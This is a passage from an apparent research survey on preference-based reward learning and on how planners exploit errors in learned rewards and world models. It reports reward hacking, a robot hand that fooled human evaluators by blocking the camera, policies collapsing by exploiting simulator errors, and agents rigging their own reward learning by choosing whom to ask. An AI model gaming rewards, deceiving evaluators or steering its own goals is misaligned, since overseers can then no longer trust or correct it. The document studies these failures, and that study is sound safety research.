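DROPJ also asks for the reasons behind preferences. The user compares two clips and reports whether either is unsafe. If exactly one is, the reward model trains towards a 100% chance that the user prefers the safe clip. If both are safe, it trains towards 75% for the preferred one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 75% chance corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1, but no finite difference gives 100%, so training keeps widening the gap in reward between safe and unsafe clips. The resulting car slowed down for bends. It spent significantly less time on the grass and covered less of the track than cars trained on plain preferences.

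Some imagined clips are not worth showing because the transition model is too uncertain about them. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has a fixed set of recorded transitions and can only ask for comparisons. Its method, Sim-OPRL, finds the best policy for each reward that fits the answers so far, while penalising policies that enter regions where the transition model is uncertain. It then picks the two policies whose imagined results are hardest to rank and asks the person to compare a trajectory from each.

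Their analysis shows how a poor transition model makes feedback more expensive. Let ε be the loss in performance that the designer will accept, and ε_T the loss that errors in the transition model would cause even if the learner knew the true reward. The number of comparisons needed is of order

log(1/δ) / (ε − ε_T)²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the designer accepts a loss of 20 points, a model that costs 15 points needs four times as many comparisons as one that costs 10. If the model alone costs 20 points, the formula gives no number of comparisons that would be enough.

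In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Choosing the most uncertain pairs of recorded trajectories took about 642 comparisons, and a method that could try its policies in the true environment needed 75. Pace and colleagues add that imagined patients have a practical advantage in medicine, where access to real records is tightly controlled.

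### Judging success and judging realism

Suppose a learned model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through one of the walls. The learner shows a person two clips with the same start and goal. In one, the agent walks round the wall and arrives in seven steps. In the other, it goes through the wall and arrives in three. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use this example to distinguish asking which clip is better at the task from asking which is more physically realistic. The same person may choose the three-step clip when asked the first question and the seven-step one when asked the second.

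A person who chooses the three-step clip is reporting their preference correctly, since arriving sooner would be better if it were possible. But the choice gives the learner no evidence that its model is wrong, and it makes a planner more likely to head for the wall.

Rejecting the clip causes a different error if the learner treats the answer as a statement about success. Suppose the person rejects it nine times in ten because walls are solid. The reward model must then score it about 2.2 lower than the other clip, and may attach the penalty to the squares beside the wall. If a door is later added there, the agent will avoid it.

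An impossible scene does no harm when the user judges only where the agent ends up. In ReQueST's queries on the flat map, the agent jumped across the map in a single step, which no real agent could do. But the user labelled only the place where it landed, and a trap is unsafe however the agent got there.

Blurred scenes are harder to deal with. In the 3D arena, imagined apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw a reward of zero if they couldn't tell what was happening and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. The learned rewards then rose and fell as the apples appeared and disappeared. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's mistakes came from poor image quality rather than careless drawing. More exploration might not fix this, because a dynamics model trained on 100,000 trajectories still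 had the same faults.

A crude model can sometimes be good enough. Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained their Car Racing simulator on 25 recorded trajectories instead of 600, and it could then barely generate bends. With DROPJ, the car's performance still fell only slightly, apparently because "stay on the road" is easy to teach from straight stretches. With 10 trajectories, the car could hardly drive.

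### Training the transition model on comparisons

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use answers about realism to correct the transition model itself. For a clip σ, let

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T(s'|s,a), with the sum over the steps in the clip,

where T is the learned transition model. This is the log probability that the model gives to the clip's outcomes. The researchers put it where the Bradley-Terry formula normally has the sum of rewards:

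P(A more realistic than B) = exp ℓ(A) / (exp ℓ(A) + exp ℓ(B))

The loss is

−Σ log P(chosen clip more realistic than rejected clip), with the sum over all comparisons.

Training therefore changes T so that the clips people call realistic become more probable than the clips they reject. Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the model gives it a 20% chance of passing through and a 10% chance of stopping. The formula predicts that a person will call stopping more realistic a third of the time. If the person does choose stopping, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1, and training raises the probability of stopping and lowers that of passing through.

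Learning a whole transition model this way takes a lot of feedback, because each comparison carries at most one bit of information and the model has to predict complete next states. Starting from scratch in four small puzzle games, the learner needed about a million comparisons to match or beat a model trained on a thousand observed transitions. Kazantzidis and colleagues' users took about seven seconds to compare two driving clips. At that rate, a million comparisons would take almost 2,000 hours.

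RENEW, the practical version, starts from a model already trained on recorded transitions and uses the comparisons where that model is likely to be wrong. An ensemble of three networks predicts next states. RENEW picks starting states with probability proportional to the networks' disagreement, generates several possible outcomes of an action, and has a person choose the most plausible. After training on the answers, it measures the disagreement again and repeats.

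The table shows the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly in random mazes. The first row shows the model before any comparisons, and the other rows show it after 1,600 labels.

| Queries | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 | 15 by 15 | 20 by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Uniform | 89.7 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| RENEW | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

At seven seconds each, 1,600 comparisons would take about three hours. Choosing the queries also preserved what the model had already learned. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, 100,000 labels on uniformly chosen states left the model worse than before, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. In two simple control problems with continuous states, however, uniform queries usually did better when each query compared two outcomes, because disagreement between the networks was a less reliable sign of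 error.

A program, not a person, answered these questions. This synthetic oracle knew the true next state and always chose the imagined outcome closest to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that learning from such an oracle is in effect a weaker form of learning from the true transitions. They measured how accurate the predictions were and how much the networks disagreed, but did not test whether an agent planning in the repaired model stopped walking through walls.

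The formula can also get the odds of chance outcomes wrong. If an action leads to one state 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time, the formula recovers those odds only if people call the first outcome more realistic 70% of the time. If they always pick the likelier outcome, the model will learn to predict it every time.

### Whose physics?

People are good at spotting an object that passes through a wall or vanishes, and RENEW targets only errors that obvious. People would probably miss a braking distance that is 10% too short. A program might be able to do some of this checking. *WorldPhy* (2026) reports that its automatic judge of robot videos agreed with human preferences on 39 of 50 pairs of generated clips.

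People may be confidently wrong on subtler questions. If the Lunar Lander players really believed that the game ran more slowly than it did, a craft falling at the correct speed might look too fast to them, and training on their answers would make an accurate model worse. A person's judgement of realism is evidence of how they believe the dynamics work, and it is evidence of the real dynamics only to the extent that those beliefs are right.

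Such answers may therefore also be useful for detecting a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. In the earlier example of the two doors, a learner could show the person two clips, one in which the left door opens onto the kitchen and one in which it opens onto the garden, and ask which is more realistic. The answer would help show whether the person is confused about the doors, which choices alone cannot reveal.

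People's beliefs about the dynamics also affect their ordinary judgements of success. If a clip ends with a car heading for a bend, the person scoring it has to guess whether the car will get round, so a nervous driver and a racing driver may score the same clip differently.

### Evaluators who misread what they see

A person with accurate beliefs about physics can still be wrong about what a clip shows. In a well-known 2017 case, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. People approved of this, and the robot learned to put its hand there.

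Consistently failing to notice one kind of danger matters more than making scattered mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, and DROPJ's car drove only slightly worse. When the errors affected pairs with an unsafe clip, its performance collapsed once they exceeded about 15%. Evaluators who consistently miss a danger would make errors on these unsafe pairs.

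*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling what the evaluator believes happened and applying the feedback to that belief. If the learner knows that the evaluator mistook a hand in front of the ball for a grasp, it should conclude that grasping is good and that putting a hand in front of the ball has earned nothing.

They describe behaviour by a list of features. Let λ(ξ) be the true strength of each feature in a trajectory ξ, ε(o) the strengths that the evaluator believes are present after seeing an observation o, and R the value the evaluator places on each feature. Then

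feedback on o = Σ ε(o) R and true value of ξ = Σ λ(ξ) R, with both sums over the features.

The learner is assumed to know λ and ε. It solves the first equation for R and uses the second to decide what to do.

Suppose an evaluator scores computer code on features that include whether it works and whether it has a security hole. The evaluator misses the hole in a working program and gives it 2. From this program alone, the learner can infer that working code is worth 2, but the hole could have any value, even a positive one. The evaluator then notices the hole in another working program and gives it −8. The hole must be worth −10, so the first program was really worth −8 too. A learner that assumed the evaluator had seen both holes could not explain why two identical programs scored 2 and −8.

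Evaluators don't need to judge everything correctly. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true values if the feature list of every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator believed after seeing some set of observations. In practice, the evaluator must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, and the learner must know when the evaluator notices it. For example, if evaluators never notice security holes, the learner can't learn from their feedback that security holes are bad.

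Knowing ε is the hard part. In the 3D study, the instruction to treat half-visible apples as absent specified a small part of it, because a learner could apply the same rule when reading the sketches. For harder cases, Lang and Forré suggest replacing the hand-written feature list with the internal representations of a large AI model. A capable model would stand in for λ, and the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and weaker version of it, would stand in for ε. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. A model can imitate a person's answers without sharing the person's blind spots internally, and if its ε includes a flaw that the evaluator missed, the learner will interpret the evaluator's approval as approval of the flaw.

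## How planning exploits errors in a learned model or reward

A learner uses its estimated reward and transition model to score each plan it considers, then carries out the plan with the highest score. Errors in these estimates do harm when they change the ranking so that the learner prefers a worse plan, but not when they raise or lower all the scores together. Searching over more plans makes such a mistake more likely, because the highest-scoring plan is often one whose score the errors have inflated.

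### Reversed rankings

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking through such reversals. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π') and J₂(π) < J₂(π'),

where J₁ uses one reward function and J₂ uses the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation with the same two inequalities, but there the reward stays fixed and J₁ and J₂ use different transition models. In both cases, if J₁ is the truth and J₂ is the learner's estimate, the learner prefers π' although π is better.

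Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much to the owner. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the reward counts.

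*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot's world model predicting a successful grasp from actions that fail on the real robot. A planner could exploit this error by choosing those actions over a grasp that works, even if its reward for lifting the object is correct.

Errors in the reward and the transition model can also combine to reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. Suppose a road is certain to yield 1, while a shortcut has a 40% chance of reaching a goal worth 2 and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected value is 0.8. A learner that overestimates the goal's worth at 2.4 values the shortcut at 0.96, and one that overestimates the chance of success at 45% values it at 0.9, so both still take the road. A learner that makes both mistakes values the shortcut at 1.08 and takes it.

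In value learning, errors in the reward and the transition model are often linked, because the learner infers the reward through its transition model, and linked errors may cancel. Suppose the shortcut really works half the time, and a commuter who knows this takes it on 60% of trips. Under soft choice, the shortcut is worth 1.41 to the commuter, so the goal is worth 2.81. A learner that puts the success rate at 80% infers a goal worth only 1.76, but it still values the shortcut at 1.41 and ranks the routes correctly. If it later corrects the success rate to 50% without inferring the reward again, it values the shortcut at 0.88 and switches to the road, so the more accurate transition model reverses its ranking.

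A bad plan alone is not enough to tell whether the learned reward or the learned transition model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would cause the same reversal in the real environment. The converse is false, because if rewards depend only on which button the agent presses, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking but no transition model can.

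### How errors grow with the planning horizon

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its real value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of any state, and ε_T the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. For every policy, the error in value is at most

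ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 when the discount γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon, while the transition term grows with the square of the horizon, because one wrong prediction about where the agent goes affects all the rewards that follow.

Lobel and Parr showed that the transition term is far too large for long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than 100%. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions of states instead. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, the two distributions still share at least 99% after one step, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred. The resulting bound is

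1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also prove that no smaller bound is possible. In their example, the agent in the real environment stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while in the model it has a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward.

The table gives both bounds for a model that predicts rewards perfectly and misplaces one percentage point of probability, so that ε_T is 0.02.

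| Discount | Largest possible total reward | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

With a horizon of 10 steps, this error can change a policy's value by about 8% of the possible total, and with a horizon of 1,000 steps, by 91%. An error of 0.01 in the rewards alone would never change the value by more than 1% of the total.

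These figures apply to one policy at a time. A planner that picks the best policy according to its model may overestimate that policy's value by the full bound and underestimate the value of the truly best policy by as much. The chosen policy's true value can therefore fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, or about 1.65 out of 10 in the first row.

The lemma also assumes that the error limits hold in every state, but a learned model is accurate mainly near its data. Wei and colleagues, in their survey of objective mismatch, quote a version of the lemma that measures the model's error only under the policy that collected the data. This version has a second term that grows as the new policy departs from the old one. When a planner finds a policy that seems much better than the recorded behaviour, the guarantee that it is better is therefore weaker.

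### Why some reversal is almost always possible

The lemma bounds the size of errors, but even small errors can change how two policies rank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when a model that differs from reality can still rank every pair of policies correctly.

Suppose the model and reality agree on which policy is best and which is worst, but a third policy's value is 30% of the way from worst to best in reality and 70% of the way in the model. If policies can be randomized, another option is to toss a fair coin at the start and follow either the best or the worst policy throughout, depending on the result. Its expected value is 50% of the way from worst to best in both, so it beats the third policy in reality and loses to it in the model. The same argument applies when the reward is wrong instead of the model.

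Most agents use stationary policies, which choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state and so cannot depend on an earlier coin toss. Skalse and colleagues' proof for these policies uses the fact that J(π) is a weighted sum. For each state and action, the discounted number of times the policy takes that action there is multiplied by the reward for taking it, and the results are added up. With fixed dynamics, a policy has the same visit counts under both reward functions, so J₁ and J₂ are weighted sums of the same quantities. If two such sums never rank any two points in a solid region in opposite orders, they must give the same ranking everywhere.

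This proof does not work for transition models, because changing the transitions changes the visit counts. Value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. For example, an agent might receive a reward of 1 per step in a state where it stays with probability q and otherwise leaves for good. Halving the reward halves the state's value. With a discount of 0.9, the value is 10 if q is 1 and 1 if q is 0, but only 1.8 if q is 0.5, far below 5.5, the average of the other two values. Transition probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1, so a proof cannot reverse their signs or rescale them as it can with rewards.

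The paper avoids this by considering small changes to a policy. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it has a gradient, which lists how fast the value changes as each probability changes. Suppose that making one action likelier in state A raises the value at a rate of 2 in reality and 1 in the model, while for an action in state B the rates are 1 and 2. If we raise the first probability by one percentage point and lower the second by the same amount, the value rises by about 0.01 in reality and falls by about 0.01 in the model, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

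Such a change exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. Avoiding every reversal would require the gradients to point the same way at every policy in the region. Because the returns are ratios of polynomials, this agreement would extend to all policies, and the model's ranking of policies would match the true ranking exactly.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some randomised policy and all the policies sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The policies within any fixed distance of the best possible value form such a set, as do the policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state. Ruling out poor or erratic policies therefore does not remove the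 problem.

For finite lists of policies, which contain no open subset, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. The proxy turns some strict preferences into ties, or ties into preferences, but reverses none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and shows that the guarantee fails for transition models. Its counterexample has two states and gives a reward of 1 for the right action in each. One policy always takes the right action, one takes it in only one state, and one never takes it. Every transition model ranks them in that order, from best to worst, so none provides the different ranking that the guarantee requires.

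Although the paper presents this as bad news, planning cannot exploit model errors in the counterexample, because even a wildly inaccurate model ranks the three policies correctly. The counterexample shows that a usefully simplified model need not exist, and the conditions under which one does exist remain an open question. For a finite list of policies, the simulation lemma implies that the model cannot reverse the order of any two whose real values differ by more than twice the lemma's bound.

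### The safe horizon

Larger sets contain policies whose values are arbitrarily close, and a very small error can swap two of those. Confusing a policy worth 5.000 with one worth 5.001 hardly matters. The paper therefore also defines ε-exploitability, which requires reality to prefer one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action. No such pair exists if the effective horizon is at most

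H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a transition error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. This tolerance equals the maximum reward for a single step, and the maximum total is 11. The safe horizon grows more slowly than the error shrinks. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, lengthens the horizon to 101 steps.

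The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound, because if the model and the true environment rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than ε, the model's value for at least one of them must be wrong by more than ε. The formula is also exact in the worst case. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step, one action always keeps the agent there, and another makes it leave 1% of the time. If the model swaps the effects of these two actions, the reversal is as large as the formula allows.

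The formula requires δ for every state and action, including those nobody has tried. A designer who knew these values would already have a good idea of where the model was wrong.

### From possible reversals to actual losses

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will ever choose between those two policies or would lose much by choosing wrongly. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, calling hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". A reversal counts even if no training process would reach one of the policies. For instance, a dishwashing robot's reward may undervalue solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to learn how to do that.

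*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition of an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, because only the true reward, up to scaling, satisfies it. It argues that a useful definition of reward hacking should apply only to proxies that were reasonable in the first place and specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

The size of a model's error is also a poor guide to the size of the reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several transition models for a three-state problem with a discount of 0.9, using policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state. A model that misplaced up to 81% of the transition probability for an action was exploitable only up to a tolerance of 0.66, while one that misplaced up to 64% was exploitable up to 4.35. A third, with an error of 14%, ranked all these policies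 correctly. The worst-case bounds on the reversal for these three models, in the same order, were 8.79, 8.52 and 5.58.

Planners search for policies with high scores, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that exploitation is concentrated where the model is uncertain. This is why pessimism, worst-case planning and correcting the model with people's judgements of realism can all help without making the model perfect. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Pan and others, who built imperfect reward functions by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

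### Exploitation in a learned game

The clearest recent measurement is in Kieto's *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026). Kieto trained a neural network to simulate a computer game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Kieto then trained a policy in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps, compared with the usual 15 to 20 for similar systems, and tested it in real games against the game's built-in opponent.

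In two training runs, the policy improved to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. This kept happening after Kieto restarted training from a better version. No measurement inside the simulation revealed the collapse. During one collapse, the simulated reward correlated only 0.23 with real wins. In the real games, kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to stop fighting.

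Errors in the reward and the model together made avoiding fights look like a good strategy. The reward included a penalty for dying, although a team can lose heroes and still win, and the model overestimated the experience points that heroes gained by staying safe.

The model predicted the right number of falling towers on games like those in its training data, but 1.79 times the real number on games played by the final policy. Destroying towers earns rewards, so these errors raised the policy's predicted reward.

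Kieto stopped the collapse by repeatedly retraining the model on the policy's latest real games, removing the death penalty, and penalising the policy for departing from the version that had done best in real games. The policy then won 70% of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the supplied opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself. In a separate comparison with otherwise identical training, policies won 58% of games after practising in a retrained model and 49% after practising in the original. The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions of the policy.

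### Exploitation in robot world models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured reversals more directly in *GroundedDream*, by giving video world models successful and failed sequences of robot actions. Their starting model ranked a failed sequence above a successful one in about 29% of pairs. The rate was 15% after they trained the model to match how recorded scenes change. When a policy practises in the model, a second learned network classifies the generated video as a success or failure, so errors in the two networks can combine. Even so, practice in the starting model raised the success rate on a real robot by 8 percentage points, and practice in the improved model raised it by 20.

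A learned model's errors tend to make bad policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success rates for four policies on three two-armed tasks, and finds that a baseline world model often shows failed grasps as completed. On a line fitted to its predictions, a policy that never succeeds has a predicted success rate of about 9%. The paper's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, and ranked the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. These results are good evidence that the model can evaluate policies trained outside it, but a policy trained inside it could learn to exploit its remaining errors.

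Jiang and colleagues tested policies trained inside a world model, giving every method the same number of real attempts. A method that treats the world model as an ordinary simulator raised average success on simulated tasks from 40.5% to 50.9%, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. Their own method raised the average to 69.5% and success on the longest tasks to 35.8%. It starts some imagined episodes shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp, so that errors have fewer steps to build up, and it retrains the model on the improved policy's behaviour. It also uses a better video model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from preventing exploitation. *HaWMPO* (2026) reduces the influence of imagined episodes that seem unreliable. On a similar test, it reached 63.7%, compared with 56.8% for the same ordinary-simulator method and 48.7% without practice.

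The problem can almost disappear when plans are short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that the differences are small because the prediction horizon is short and the agent replans at every step. The simulation lemma would lead us to expect this, although the result comes from one task.

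In all these studies, the researchers knew what counted as success and could check it outside the learned model, but a value learner has only its estimate of the reward. Without the win and loss results from Kieto's game, the collapsing runs would have looked like steady progress.

### Acting while the reward estimate is changing

A further risk arises if the agent starts acting before it has finished learning the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that maximises its expected score under whichever reward function it will have learned by the end. Dewey's proposed value learners choose their actions in the same way. If the agent's actions affect what it learns, it can raise its expected score by steering its learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

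In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier, so the child expects a reward of 10 if its goal is to be a banker and 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Yet for the same career, asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions.

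Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions that a learning process should meet. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a limited sense, because for any unriggable process one can construct a larger set of possible environments and an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function.

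If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently has a 50% chance of either answer, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because the child cannot make "banker" more likely but can still change the answer by choosing which parent to ask. In a small grid world where every step costs 0.1, the agent asks the father because he is nearer, and expects a score of 5.2. If the mother's answer is correct, the agent actually scores 2.45 on average, but could have scored 5.0 by asking her.

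A riggable process can also lead an agent to avoid learning altogether. Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and an agent that has not asked treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The agent can predict the answer, so it avoids asking and heads for the money. It expects to score 4.9 but scores −0.1 under the correct reward. Going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

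All of this can happen when the transition model is correct. The agent can avoid the unwelcome answer because it predicts its parents correctly. Better predictions of people therefore reduce model exploitation but make rigging easier.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. Asking the father does not change what she would have said, so the agent gains nothing by steering the answers. But it may now have to predict her reply without hearing it, and if its model of her is wrong, it will pursue the wrong reward. The designer must also specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem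 for anyone who hopes to correct the agent's goals as it learns.
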